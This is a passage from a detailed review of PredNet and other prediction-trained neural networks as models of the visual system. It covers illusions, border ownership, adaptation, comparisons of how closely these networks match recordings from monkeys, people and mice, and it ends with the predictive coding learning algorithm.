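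Videos with different action labels may look nearly the same until the last moment. For example, PredNet can predict almost every frame of someone putting a cup on a table without distinguishing this from someone only pretending to. A control experiment by Rane and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained PredNet+ on videos of a handwritten digit moving over a fixed background, with the direction of movement as the label. This label specified what would happen next, and adding it to the training reduced the prediction error by about 4%, whereas the action labels had made predictions worse.

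Pixel error also gives larger areas more weight, regardless of their importance. PredNet's driving frames measure 128 by 160 pixels, so an object 20 pixels square covers about 2% of the image. Getting that object's brightness wrong by 51 levels out of 256 adds about as much to the average error as getting every pixel in the frame wrong by one level. An error in predicting a distant pedestrian can therefore add less to the loss than a slight error in the brightness of the sky.

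The short interval between frames makes it even easier for the network to ignore objects. Over a tenth of a second, a person at the kerb can look as motionless as a lamp post, so copying the previous frame works for both. After two seconds, the person may be in the road. If the network had to predict further ahead, treating the two alike would produce larger errors, but there would also be more possible futures. A network that has to give a single prediction will tend to blur these together, as PredNet did with the thumb. Rane and colleagues therefore suggest adding higher layers that predict over longer time scales, and representation units that hold several possible futures for the network to sample from.

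## Does PredNet reproduce known effects in neurons and perception?

A network can respond to pictures much as the visual system does even if it is poor at naming actions. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, tested PredNet for six effects that earlier researchers had found in monkeys or people. They published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A neural network trained for prediction mimics diverse features of biological neurons* (2020). Except in the face tests, they used an Lall network trained on the KITTI driving videos. They changed the network's representation units so that, like firing rates, their activity could not be negative.

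Five of the effects concern the activity of units, and the sixth, the flash-lag illusion, concerns the predicted image. In the table, "layer inputs" are the Aₗ units. Above the pixel layer, these units hold filtered errors from the layer below.

| Effect | Error units | Layer inputs | Representation units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts when an object appears or disappears | Yes | Yes | Yes, but more varied |
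| Median fall in length suppression when feedback is cut (layer 1) | 16% | 33% | 2%, not significant |
| Extra response to an unexpected image | 90% to 308% | 78% to 109% | 18% to 30% |
| Stronger response to caricatures after training on turning faces | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Preference for illusory contours over similar figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Surprise and suppression

Many visual neurons fire briefly when a picture appears, fall almost silent while it stays, and fire again when it disappears. Lotter and colleagues showed PredNet 25 objects, each on a grey background for six frames, and found both bursts. Error units are almost bound to respond this way, because the error is large when the object unpredictably appears or disappears and shrinks in between, when the network predicts that the object will stay. The bursts in the representation units are less inevitable, but they may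 simply result from the errors these units receive as input.

The response to unexpected images has a similar explanation. Meyer and Olson showed monkeys pairs of images in a fixed order, more than 800 times per pair. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a high visual area that responds to objects, then fired much more strongly when the second image was not the usual one. Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on five pairs for 800 rounds and then broke up the pairs. The large response of the error units confirms that the network had learned the pairs, but error units respond to wrong predictions by design. The representation units are a better test of whether PredNet reproduces the effect, and their response rose much less.

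Length suppression, the endstopping that Rao and Ballard set out to explain, is more informative. Lotter and colleagues showed PredNet bars of different lengths, then removed the feedback from layer 2's representation units to layer 1's. Suppression decreased in the error units, as it did in V1 when Nassi and colleagues cooled V2. The representation units showed little suppression on average, with or without feedback. Rao and Ballard's model predicts this pattern.

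However, the fall was largest in the layer inputs, which PredNet computes from the errors at the pixel layer. Removing feedback can affect these inputs only by changing the pixel prediction, so much of the suppression in layer 1 probably comes from the subtraction at the pixel layer rather than from layer 1's own. Error units may also be unnecessary, since the network of Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues showed feedback-dependent suppression without passing errors upward.

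### Faces, illusory contours and flashes

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex often fire more strongly the further a face is from the average face, so they tend to respond more to a caricature than to the original. Lotter and colleagues showed PredNet 200 new faces at increasing levels of caricature. Even a PredNet with random weights responded more to the caricatures, probably because they have higher contrast and sharper edges. Training on turning faces made this preference much stronger in the error units, while training on the same images as stills did less to strengthen it. The preference was strongest when the training faces varied half as much, which made each caricature more unusual.

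These controls suggest that experience with faces and prediction over time both contribute. But Lotter and colleagues also trained VGG16, a feedforward image-recognition network, to judge whether two pictures showed the same person. After this training, VGG16 also responded more strongly to caricatures, though somewhat less so than PredNet's error units did. The effect therefore doesn't require error units or a prediction task.

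In the Kanizsa square, four discs, each with a wedge cut out, make people see the edges of a square that isn't drawn. Some V1 neurons respond to these illusory contours, but later than to real edges. Layer 1 of PredNet also responded later to the illusory contours than to real edges, by one frame. Layer 2's error units peaked one frame before layer 1's, as expected if the signal reaches layer 1 from higher layers.

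Lotter and colleagues measured the preference for the illusion as (Rᵢ − R꜀)/(Rᵢ + R꜀), where Rᵢ is the response to the illusion and R꜀ the response to a similar figure without it. They averaged this index for each of six groups of units and each of two such figures. All 12 averages were positive, but only six differed significantly from zero. The averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, compared with 0.04 to 0.31 in two monkeys. An index of 0.15 means that the response to the illusion was about 35% stronger than the response to the similar figure.

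Researchers disagree about whether networks without prediction share this effect. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2022) describes two earlier studies of image-recognition networks. One concluded that such networks do not perceive illusory contours, while the other found that several do complete shapes from edge fragments.

In the flash-lag illusion, a bar that flashes in line with a moving bar seems to lag behind it. Lotter and colleagues showed PredNet an inner bar that turned 6 degrees per frame and an outer bar that flashed every sixth frame, aligned with the inner one. In the frame predicted just after a flash, the outer bar was 6.8 degrees behind the inner bar on average. PredNet moved the inner bar forward, to within 1.4 degrees of its true position, and left the outer bar roughly where it last appeared. Any network that continues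 smooth motion and copies what it can't predict should produce a lag of about one frame's rotation, with or without error units.

Lotter and colleagues claim only that PredNet is sufficient to produce these effects, not that its architecture is required. Measuring what the error units contribute would require running the same tests on the group's 2016 control network, which passes activations upward instead of errors. They did not test this network for any of the six effects in the 2018 preprint.

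### The rotating snakes

The Rotating Snakes illusion, by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, is a still picture of rings made of repeating black, blue, white and yellow segments. Most people see the rings turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained PredNet on about five hours of video from cameras worn by visitors to Disney World. They gave the trained network 20 identical frames of the illusion and had it predict the next two, using its first prediction as input for the second. They compared the two predictions with an optical-flow algorithm, which estimates how far each part of a picture has moved.

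The rings turned in the direction people see. In a picture with four rings, some turned clockwise and others anticlockwise, again as people see them. Rearranged rings that look still to people produced almost no rotation. The illusion emerged only after about 400,000 training frames, whereas the network needed only 40,000 to predict the turning of a real propeller.

In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (2022), Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues gave the same trained network 1,500 pictures. The predicted motion averaged 0.71 units for 300 motion illusions and between 0.035 and 0.052 for paintings and photographs. The network also predicted motion in parts of a few ordinary pictures. The researchers made ring patterns from two of these parts, and all five people they tested saw the rings rotate. They saw one pattern rotate in the direction the network's predictions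 suggested and the other in the opposite direction.

One trained network can't show that predictive coding reliably produces the illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, first confirmed the result with a newer network from Watanabe's group. The original training video had a fault that repeated frames, according to the notes to the group's *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*. Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten more PredNets on the same footage from different random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one the reverse, and five weak motion or no rotation. For a coloured version of the related Fraser–Wilcox illusion, four predicted clockwise rotation and four anticlockwise.

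People also differed in Fraser and Wilcox's original experiment, where 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it in the less common direction, or saw it alternate. Disagreement among networks is therefore not enough to reject PredNet as a model. The greyscale results are stronger evidence against it. People see the illusion clearly in a greyscale version of the snakes, but none of the ten networks predicted rotation for it, and neither did ten others trained on greyscale video.

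Kirubeswaran and Storrs also looked for the mechanism behind the illusion. One theory is that neurons respond sooner to some segments than to others. Recordings from macaques show such differences, but PredNet's lowest layer responded to white, blue and light grey bars in the same frame. Kirubeswaran and Storrs also showed Watanabe's newer network bars that shaded from one colour to another. The motion it predicted depended on contrast with the background, whereas the motion people see depends mainly on luminance.

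The rotation may have a simpler explanation. Kojima, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026), in *Perceptual distortions in PredNet and quantification of top-down/bottom-up flow*, found that blurring the picture is enough to produce it. They suggest that PredNet blurs the image as it begins to extrapolate, and that the optical-flow algorithm registers the blur as motion. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness values of 0, 0, 90, 60, 30, 0 and 0, the peak is at the third pixel. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the third to 50 and leaves the fourth at 60, so the peak moves one pixel to the right. In a symmetrical pattern, such as 0, 60, 90, 60 and 0, the peak stays where it was. Blurring would therefore move the asymmetrical pattern of the snakes but not the symmetrical one that Kirubeswaran and Storrs used as a control. The same blur should also move a greyscale pattern, though,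 so it is probably not the whole explanation.

Kojima and colleagues also question how Watanabe's group trained the network. PredNet normally clears its memory between short clips, but Watanabe's version carried it over throughout the video. When Kojima and colleagues trained networks this way, with a loss on pixel errors alone, the predictions had lasting blur, faded colours or excess brightness, and they differed from one random start to another. Also penalising errors in the top layer reduced the distortions. This instability may not explain the disagreement among Kirubeswaran and Storrs's ten networks, because they describe training on 20-frame sequences that each began with all activity at zero.

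Networks designed for other tasks can partly reproduce the illusion. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten networks that estimate motion, not including PredNet. Most of the ten had been trained on videos in which the true motion was known. Most failed, but one, Dual, produced patchy rotation in the right direction for greyscale and blue–yellow snakes when the picture jumped slightly, as it does on the retina during an eye movement. For red–green snakes, the rotation was often reversed. Dual combines a pathway for moving patterns of brightness with one for more complex features, and removing either pathway greatly weakened the effect.

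Dual does not predict frames or compute prediction errors between its layers, so neither is necessary for at least a partial illusion. Like people, but unlike PredNet, it responds to the greyscale version. It also needs a change in the image, whereas PredNet's rotation appeared after 20 identical frames. Kirubeswaran and Storrs point out that people seem to need some change too, such as an eye movement or the sudden appearance of the picture.

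### Which side owns the edge?

An edge between a light region and a dark one could be the right side of a light square or the left side of a dark square. Some neurons in V2 and V4 fire more when the object is on one side of the edge than on the other, even though the image inside their receptive fields is the same. This signal, called border ownership, could help the brain separate objects from their background.

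Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, looked for these signals in a PredNet trained on KITTI. They selected units whose receptive fields contained only one edge of a square, and compared each unit's responses with the square on one side of that edge and on the other. In the three higher layers, 20% to 40% of the selected error units consistently responded more strongly to the square on one side, compared with 8.7% in the pixel layer and 5% expected by chance. The proportion also exceeded chance among representation units in layers 1 and 2.

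Like those of neurons, the units' preferences held when the square changed size or position. They also persisted for several frames after the rest of the square disappeared and left an ambiguous edge, much as the signal in monkeys lasts for hundreds of milliseconds. The units differed from neurons in how they responded to fragments of the square outside the receptive field. In monkeys, fragments on the preferred side weakly raise the response and those on the other side strongly lower it. In PredNet, fragments on both sides often changed the response in the same direction, though by different amounts.

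Ye and colleagues also trained a PredNet on sequences of identical frames. It had the same wiring and error units, but no more border-ownership units than expected by chance. The architecture alone is therefore not enough, and training on moving scenes matters. The control does not rule out training tasks other than prediction, since a network can reproduce identical frames just by copying them. Ye and colleagues cite a network that developed border-ownership units on a different task, when other researchers trained it with labels to separate handwritten digits from their background.

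Ye and colleagues tested whether PredNet uses these border-ownership units by setting their activity to zero. In videos of moving squares, this generally raised the prediction error more than silencing the same number of other selected units, even when the two groups had been equally active. Silencing border-ownership units in layer 2 also raised the error more on 41 driving videos that the network had not seen in training, but the sample was too small to rule out that this was because those units were more active.

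### Adapting to a tilted pattern

Staring at a tilted pattern for a minute changes how well people can distinguish small differences in tilt. Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker (2025), in *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, measured this in five people, who judged which of two patterns was turned further clockwise. Compared with staring at a pattern with no dominant tilt, staring at a tilted one improved their judgements near that tilt, made them slightly worse a little further away, and improved them slightly at right angles to it.

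Mao and colleagues proposed that adaptation prepares the visual system for what is likely to come next. They analysed video and eye movements from people walking through a forest. When the orientation at a point in the visual field had stayed steady for three seconds, the next frame usually had a similar orientation there. A system with limited capacity would therefore benefit from encoding that orientation more precisely.

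They then gave a KITTI-trained PredNet four frames of a tilted pattern followed by one test frame, and used Fisher information to measure how precisely its lowest representation layer encoded the test pattern's tilt. If every unit has equal, independent noise, Fisher information is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in activity when the test pattern turns slightly. For example, if a turn of one degree changes one unit's activity by 3 and another's by 4, the sum is 9 + 16 = 25. A larger sum means the tilts before and after the turn are easier to tell apart.

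PredNet's precision peaked at the tilt it had just been shown and dipped nearby, as it had in people. People's precision also rose at right angles to that tilt, but PredNet's did not. The frequency of orientations in the forest videos did not rise there either, so that part of the human result remains unexplained. PredNet's units have no built-in adaptation and its weights were fixed, so the change must have come from activity carried over between frames. Here the effect is in the representation units, and it is not clear that it requires error units. Testing an untrained PredNet, and a recurrent network trained on another task, would show whether the effect comes from learning to predict or just from having a memory.

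Adaptation in the brain also differs between areas. Brands, Devore and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal dynamics of short-term neural adaptation across human visual cortex*, recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of people viewing images. Higher visual areas adapted more slowly than V1 to V3 and took longer to recover their full response to a repeated image. Mao and colleagues measured only PredNet's lowest layer, so their match with human judgements does not show whether the network reproduces this difference.

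### Grouping parts into wholes

PredNet does worst on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate parts as a whole. Psychologists can measure this by timing how quickly people find the odd one out among four pictures. Suppose each picture contains a single dot, which is in a different position in one of them. Adding a second dot in the same place in every picture doesn't add information about which picture is odd, but people find the odd picture faster because they can now compare the spacing and direction of each pair of dots.

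Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks on 500 sets of such pictures. They measured how much a network's activity differed between two pictures before and after adding the same dots to both. In their final layers, all the convolutional networks trained on labels separated the pictures better when the dots formed a close pair or a straight line, and half of them did so when the dots only added a direction. In PredNet, the added dots always made the pictures harder to tell apart. PredNet also failed the tests with more complex shapes made of lines, while the supervised networks passed some and failed others. In the dot tests, the supervised networks showed no benefit before the final layer.

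Training on labels can't fully explain the difference, because SimCLR, which learns without labels, also showed some grouping. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to PredNet, which learned from driving videos, while fifteen of the other networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs of objects. The networks also produce different kinds of output. An image classifier's final layer combines information from the whole picture, so the relation between two dots can change its output a great deal. PredNet outputs a picture, and adding the same dot to two pictures leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. That would explain why the added dots didn't help in PredNet's output, but not why they made the pictures harder to tell apart.

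## Do prediction-trained networks match brain recordings better than supervised ones?

A network can reproduce endstopping and the snakes illusion and still respond to most pictures very differently from a brain. A broader test measures brain alignment over many ordinary photographs or films. PredNet usually does badly on this test. Some other networks that learn by predicting do about as well as supervised ones, though it is less clear that prediction is the reason.

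### How researchers score a match

One way to compare a network with brain recordings is regression. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) used recordings from mice that saw 118 natural scenes 50 times each. For every neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activities to the responses to half of the scenes, then used it to predict the responses to the other half. Pairing each neuron with a single unit would be too strict, because when they used one mouse's neurons to predict another's, one-to-one pairing tended to give the worst predictions of all the methods they tried.

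The other common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares which images produce similar responses in the brain and in the network. Suppose the brain's responses differ by 0.2 for a cat and a dog, 0.7 for a cat and a car, and 0.8 for a dog and a car. If the network's differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the pairs are in the same order, so their rank correlation is a perfect 1. Plain RSA weights every unit equally, so information in a few weakly active units barely affects the score, whereas a regression can detect it. A reweighted version uses a separate set of images to set each layer's weight.

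Neurons respond slightly differently each time, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest score the noise allows, called the ceiling, for example from how well one individual's responses match another's. They then divide the model's score by this ceiling, so a correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.5 becomes 0.6. These methods vary so much that comparing scores from different studies is of little use.

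Brain-similarity scores also need to be compared with those of untrained networks. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that networks with random weights consistently match or exceed trained ones in similarity to early visual cortex. People viewed 720 pictures of objects while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The trained networks used four learning rules, including backpropagation and predictive coding. A good match with early visual areas may therefore depend little on what a network has learned.

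### Learning without labels in monkeys, people and mice

Much of this work concerns the ventral stream, the areas from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex that the brain uses to recognise objects. In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that supervised networks might explain responses in the inferior temporal cortex but unsupervised ones did not.

Fonseca (2019), in *Unsupervised predictive coding models may explain visual brain representation*, compared PredNet's representations with human brain recordings from the Algonauts Project, a public modelling challenge. The results suggested that networks trained to predict video might match fMRI responses better than supervised baselines do. But the best entry scored only 16.67% on fMRI after correction for noise, so both it and the baselines it beat matched the responses poorly. It scored 27.67% on magnetic recordings (MEG),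 which track the timing of brain activity more finely.

In a larger comparison, PredNet predicted neurons' responses less well than networks trained with a contrastive loss. *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) tested many ways of learning without labels against recordings from single neurons in monkeys. The contrastive networks predicted the responses as well as the best supervised networks, or better. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, which reaches a similar conclusion for people, this held in V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. The contrastive networks also did better than an autoencoder and networks trained to estimate depth or restore colour.

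The contrastive networks learned to match altered views of the same picture and distinguish them from other pictures, without having to predict what would come next. Their result is good evidence that a brain-like representation doesn't require labels, but not that it requires prediction. PredNet did predict the next frame, but its wiring also differs from that of the image networks, so its low score could come from either the task or the wiring.

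The ventral stream probably doesn't develop by learning from labels, because infants receive too few of them. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also trained contrastive networks on video from cameras worn on young children's heads. The match with the neurons was weaker, but most of it remained. Adding a small number of labels made the networks' mistakes more like those people make.

In mice, contrastive training has a clearer advantage. Nayebi and colleagues trained one small architecture on ImageNet in several ways and averaged its noise-corrected scores for matching neural recordings across the visual areas. The network scored 32.8% with random weights, 36.0% as an autoencoder, 36.2% with labels, and between 38.0% and 39.5% with three contrastive methods. The untrained architecture therefore accounted for most of the score, and contrastive training added about 1.5 to 2 times as many points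 as training with labels.

The same study includes a network trained by contrastive predictive coding, which learns to pick the correct future from a set of candidates. It scored 36.3%, about the same as the supervised version of the small architecture. But it had a different architecture and was not trained on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the future.

### Predicting the future without passing errors

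A research group at Oxford has made the strongest case that predicting the future itself makes a network more brain-like. Its theory of temporal prediction holds that sensory areas keep the features of the recent past that help predict the immediate future. The group had earlier applied the idea to ferret auditory cortex. Its networks pass ordinary activity from one stage to the next and use prediction errors only to change the weights during training.

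*Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (Singer, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) stacked four small convolutional networks. The first learned to predict the next frame of natural video from the previous five, and each of the others learned to predict the future activity of the one below. The first network developed units like those of the retina, which respond to small spots, when the penalty on its weights was slightly stronger than was best for prediction. The second developed units like V1 simple cells, and the third and fourth contained mostly units like complex cells, which respond to an edge wherever it falls within their receptive field.

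Singer and colleagues compared these units with neurons in macaque V1 using circular variance, which is 0 for a unit that responds to only one orientation and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all. The median for simple cells was 0.47 in the model and 0.45 in the monkeys. The medians for complex cells were further apart, at 0.85 in the model and 0.66 in the monkeys. The model therefore reproduced the order in which cell types appear along the visual pathway better than it reproduced the selectivity of complex cells.

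In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to predict natural video 40 milliseconds ahead. They then used regression to predict how V1 neurons in awake mice responded to two film clips. The scores below are correlations corrected for noise, so 1 would be perfect.

| Network | What it learned to do | Score |
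|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Name objects, from labels | 0.296 |
| Recurrent network | Predict the next frame | 0.242 |
| Same recurrent network | Remove noise from the present frame | 0.222 |
| Same recurrent network | Reproduce the present frame with little activity | 0.206 |
| No network, regression on the film itself | Nothing | 0.189 |
| Same recurrent network | Fill in missing patches of the present frame | 0.187 |
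| Feedforward network | Predict the next frame | 0.184 |
| Same recurrent network, random weights | Nothing | 0.175 |
| PredNet | Predict the next frame | 0.113 |

The recurrent versions differ only in their training, so comparing them shows the effect of the objective alone. Predicting the next frame gave the highest score of the four tasks, but its lead over removing noise could have been due to chance (p = 0.110). The architecture also mattered. Without recurrent connections, the network trained to predict did no better than a regression fitted to the film without a network.

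PredNet had also learned to predict the next frame, but it did worse than the film alone and worse than a recurrent network with random weights. Learning to predict is therefore not enough to produce a representation like that of mouse V1. The result does not show that PredNet's error units caused its poor performance, since PredNet differs from the recurrent network in many other ways.

VGG-19, the supervised network, had the best score. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues object that it is not directly comparable, because human labels gave it information the other networks lacked. That is a good reason not to treat VGG-19 as an explanation of how the mouse's cortex develops, but the other networks still predicted the recordings less well. VGG-19 may even be a weak example of a supervised network. In Nayebi and colleagues' tests on mice, the closely related VGG16 scored 26.0% with full-sized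 images and 33.2% with smaller ones, while AlexNet, a shallower supervised network, scored 37.3%.

The temporal prediction network did have a clear lead in how well its connections matched those in mouse V1. Neurons there are more likely to connect to each other if they prefer similar orientations, and their connections also depend on where their receptive fields lie. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues scored how closely each recurrent network's connections followed such patterns. The network trained to predict the next frame scored 0.68, compared with 0.49 for removing noise, 0.48 for filling in patches and 0.25 for reproducing the frame. When they used faster video to vary how far ahead a network predicted, the match was best at 33 milliseconds.

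About 6% of the network's units also responded selectively to images that broke a repeating pattern, even though the network had no built-in error units. Neurons that respond to surprises are therefore weaker evidence for a predictive coding architecture than they first appear.

### Matching areas beyond V1

Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026), in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, extended the model to the dorsal stream, the visual pathway more involved in processing motion. Their network has three groups of units with connections in both directions. To see whether it processes motion as the cortex does, they tested it with two overlapping gratings moving in different directions. People see a single pattern moving in an intermediate direction. Most V1 neurons respond to the separate gratings, while some neurons in area MT respond to the pattern as a whole. In the network,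 selectivity for the whole pattern rose from the first group to the third, and no group's average pattern selectivity differed significantly from that of the corresponding area in macaques.

An autoencoder with the same architecture showed little change from group to group. A feedforward version trained to predict showed the rise, but very few of its units responded to the whole pattern. Both the prediction task and the recurrent connections seem to have contributed.

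The researchers then used RSA to compare the networks with recordings from three visual cortical areas in mice watching natural scenes. The full network matched all three better than the autoencoder and the feedforward version did. It also matched V1 and the rostrolateral area, which probably belongs to the dorsal stream, better than an untrained copy did. In the lateromedial area, which probably belongs to the ventral stream, the advantage over the untrained copy was borderline.

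Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues report that their network matched recordings from the rostrolateral area better than VGG-19 did, with no difference between the networks in V1 or the lateromedial area. However, the article prints a p-value of 0.694 for the rostrolateral area and 0.023 for the lateromedial area. The degrees of freedom suggest that the two sets of statistics were swapped, in which case the advantage is real but modest. The advantage also makes sense, since VGG-19 was trained on still photographs and the rostrolateral area is sensitive to motion.

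### Predictive Brain Networks

The Oxford networks are small, and the 2026 version handles patches of only 20 by 40 pixels. Gütlin and colleagues asked whether a network built on predictive coding could match human visual cortex as well as large supervised networks do. Their Predictive Brain Networks (PBNs) are stacks of recurrent autoencoders. At each level, an encoder compresses the activity of the level below, and a decoder predicts that activity at the next moment. The prediction then feeds into the encoder's next step.

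Most versions learn with the loss from contrastive predictive coding. The main version blocks derivatives from crossing between levels, so each level learns from its own errors. It is not a PCN, because it still uses backpropagation among the layers within a level. Its learning is therefore "local" in a looser sense than in work on PCNs.

| Version | Loss on internal activity | Do derivatives cross levels? | Does it subtract predictions? |
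|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | No training | No |
| Backprop | Contrastive, top level only | Yes | No |
| Backprop + local loss | Contrastive, every level | Yes | No |
| Local gradients (the main version) | Contrastive, every level | No | No |
| Local gradients + subtract | Contrastive, every level | No | Yes |
| Classic PC | Squared error, every level | No | Yes |

The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. Gütlin and colleagues used the 515 photographs that all the participants had seen, which form 132,355 pairs, and applied reweighted RSA to seven visual regions. They compared the PBNs with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, two supervised networks that are among the best performers on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to neural recordings. This gave 14 comparisons for each version of the PBN, one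 for each supervised network in each region.

The main version significantly outperformed the supervised networks in 7 of its 14 comparisons and lost none. The two versions trained by backpropagation across levels won 16 of their 28 and lost 2. Blocking the derivatives therefore did little to weaken the match with brain recordings and didn't clearly improve it, so the match didn't depend on local learning.

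The two subtracting versions did much worse, losing to the supervised networks in 21 of 28 comparisons and winning only 2. They matched early visual cortex well, but their scores dropped sharply in higher areas. Gütlin and colleagues suggest that subtraction removes predictable information before it reaches the higher levels, although the brain responds strongly to things it can predict.

This is a serious problem for networks that pass only residuals upward, but it may be weaker evidence against Rao and Ballard's model, whose representation units stay active even when every error is zero. In the subtracting PBNs, the encoder receives the residual itself, as PredNet's higher layers do. The test may also have put the subtracting PBNs at a disadvantage, because each photograph was shown for three time steps and was easy to predict after the first. However, reweighting could favour the first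 step, which should have reduced this disadvantage.

All five trained PBNs matched the brain better than PredNet in every region. PredNet did not differ significantly even from the untrained PBN. Gütlin and colleagues had matched the networks for size and data, so neither explains PredNet's weaker match. The videos' low frame rate may have hurt PredNet. They ran at 3.2 frames per second, compared with about ten in Lotter and colleagues' driving videos, and PredNet tends to copy the last frame when objects move too far between frames.

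Gütlin and colleagues also fitted the brain responses with the encoders alone and then with the decoders added, to test whether the decoders, which carry the top-down predictions, explained any additional variance. In every trained version with a contrastive loss, the decoders explained more additional variance than those of the untrained network. The main version's decoders added more than the backprop version's in three regions. This may be because local learning makes the predictions more brain-like, or because training all the levels together puts more of the decoders' information into the encoders, leaving less for the decoders to add.

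### Better brain alignment without better classification

Both supervised networks classified actions more accurately than the best PBN, despite the PBNs' brain alignment. On UCF-101, a set of short videos of 101 kinds of action, linear readouts from the supervised networks reached 46.4% and 33.7% accuracy, while the best PBN reached 30.9%. On the harder Moments in Time videos, the supervised networks reached 10.2% and 6.4%, and the best PBN reached 4.4%.

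Gütlin and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour readout, which gives each clip the label of the most similar clip. On UCF-101 this produced much higher scores, up to 92.1% for a supervised network and 85.4% for a PBN. These scores probably make the networks seem to represent more about actions than they do. One network scored 63.4% with this readout but only 3.9% with a linear one. UCF-101 contains many clips from the same source video, so a network can often find the right label by matching the background, unless the test prevents matches between such clips.

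The PBNs also differed from the supervised networks in more than their training objective. They learned from video, while ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt learned from labelled photographs. The PBN encoder roughly copies ConvNeXt's layout, which makes that comparison closer, but training the same network with labels on the same videos would have shown much more about the effect of the objective.

The successful versions also learned from more than prediction errors. The researchers slightly blurred the training images, changed their hue and shifted their crops to imitate natural variation and eye movements. The contrastive loss also requires false candidates from other moments, which a brain would have to hold in memory. The classic PC version used neither the altered images nor the false candidates, but it also subtracted its predictions and lacked the other versions' memory cells, so its lower brain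 alignment can't be attributed to the loss alone.

### Shared goals or generally useful features?

If a network trained to predict matches the brain well, the brain may have the same goal, or prediction may be a good way to learn features that are useful for many purposes and that the brain acquired in some other way. Antonello and Huth argue for the second explanation in the case of language models, whose activity predicts brain responses to speech and text. In their view, these models fit the brain because they capture many properties of language, and the fit does not show that the brain works by predicting the next word.

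The visual evidence gives this objection considerable support. The contrastive networks of Zhuang and colleagues matched the ventral stream without predicting the future. Nayebi and colleagues found that their contrastive AlexNet also transferred better than its supervised counterpart to new tasks, including guiding a simulated rat-like animal to rewards, but was much worse at naming ImageNet objects (16.1% against 36.2%). The more general features fitted the mouse's cortex better than those best suited to a single human task.

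Flexible scoring methods also make it hard to tell training goals apart. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine image-recognition networks with responses in the human ventral stream. After training and reweighting, networks with quite different designs all matched the inferior temporal cortex well. A good match on such a test is therefore weak evidence for any one theory of what the cortex does.

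The Oxford group's controls are harder to explain in this way, because they keep the architecture and videos the same and change only the moment the network has to predict. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues shifted the target in small steps from the present frame to 42 milliseconds ahead. In V1 and the lateromedial area, the match stopped improving once the target was 17 milliseconds ahead. In the motion-sensitive rostrolateral area, it improved distinctly further at 25 milliseconds. It is not obvious why an extra 8 milliseconds would make a network's features more useful in general, or why only one area would benefit. A direct test would measure how well the features learned at each interval transfer to other tasks, then compare the brain match of networks whose features transfer equally well.

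## Can local prediction errors replace backpropagation?

Nearly all the networks in the brain comparisons learned by backpropagation, including the Predictive Brain Networks, which use it within each level. A predictive coding network (PCN) learns from local prediction errors instead. If this leads to the same weights as backpropagation, the representations will also be the same, and any benefit must be something else, such as speed or biological plausibility.

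Backpropagation has practical drawbacks as well as biological ones. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, points out that it requires storing the results of the forward pass and then working back through the layers in order. In a predictive coding network, all the layers can update their weights at the same time once the activities have settled.

### The energy and the algorithm

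Number the layers from 0 at the input to L at the output. Let zₗ be the activities in layer l, and Wₗ the weights leading into it. Each layer predicts the next one, and the prediction error in layer l is

εₗ = zₗ − f(Wₗzₗ₋₁)

where f is the units' nonlinear function. The energy adds up the squared errors:

E = ½ Σₗ ‖εₗ‖²/σₗ²

The variances σₗ² set how much each layer counts, as in Rao and Ballard's model. Most work on PCNs sets them all to 1. If f leaves its input unchanged, the network learns from each labelled example as follows:

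1. Fix z₀ at the input and compute the other layers in order, as in an ordinary forward pass.
2. Fix z_L at the right answer.
3. Keep the weights fixed and move every hidden activity a small step in the direction −εₗ + Wₗ₊₁ᵀεₗ₊₁. Recompute the errors and repeat until the activities stop changing.
4. Change every weight matrix Wₗ in proportion to εₗzₗ₋₁ᵀ.

Step 3 is the inference phase. The term −εₗ pulls a hidden activity toward the value the previous layer predicts for it, and the second term pulls it toward a value that better predicts the next layer. If f is nonlinear, the errors in the second term and in step 4 are also multiplied by the slope of f.

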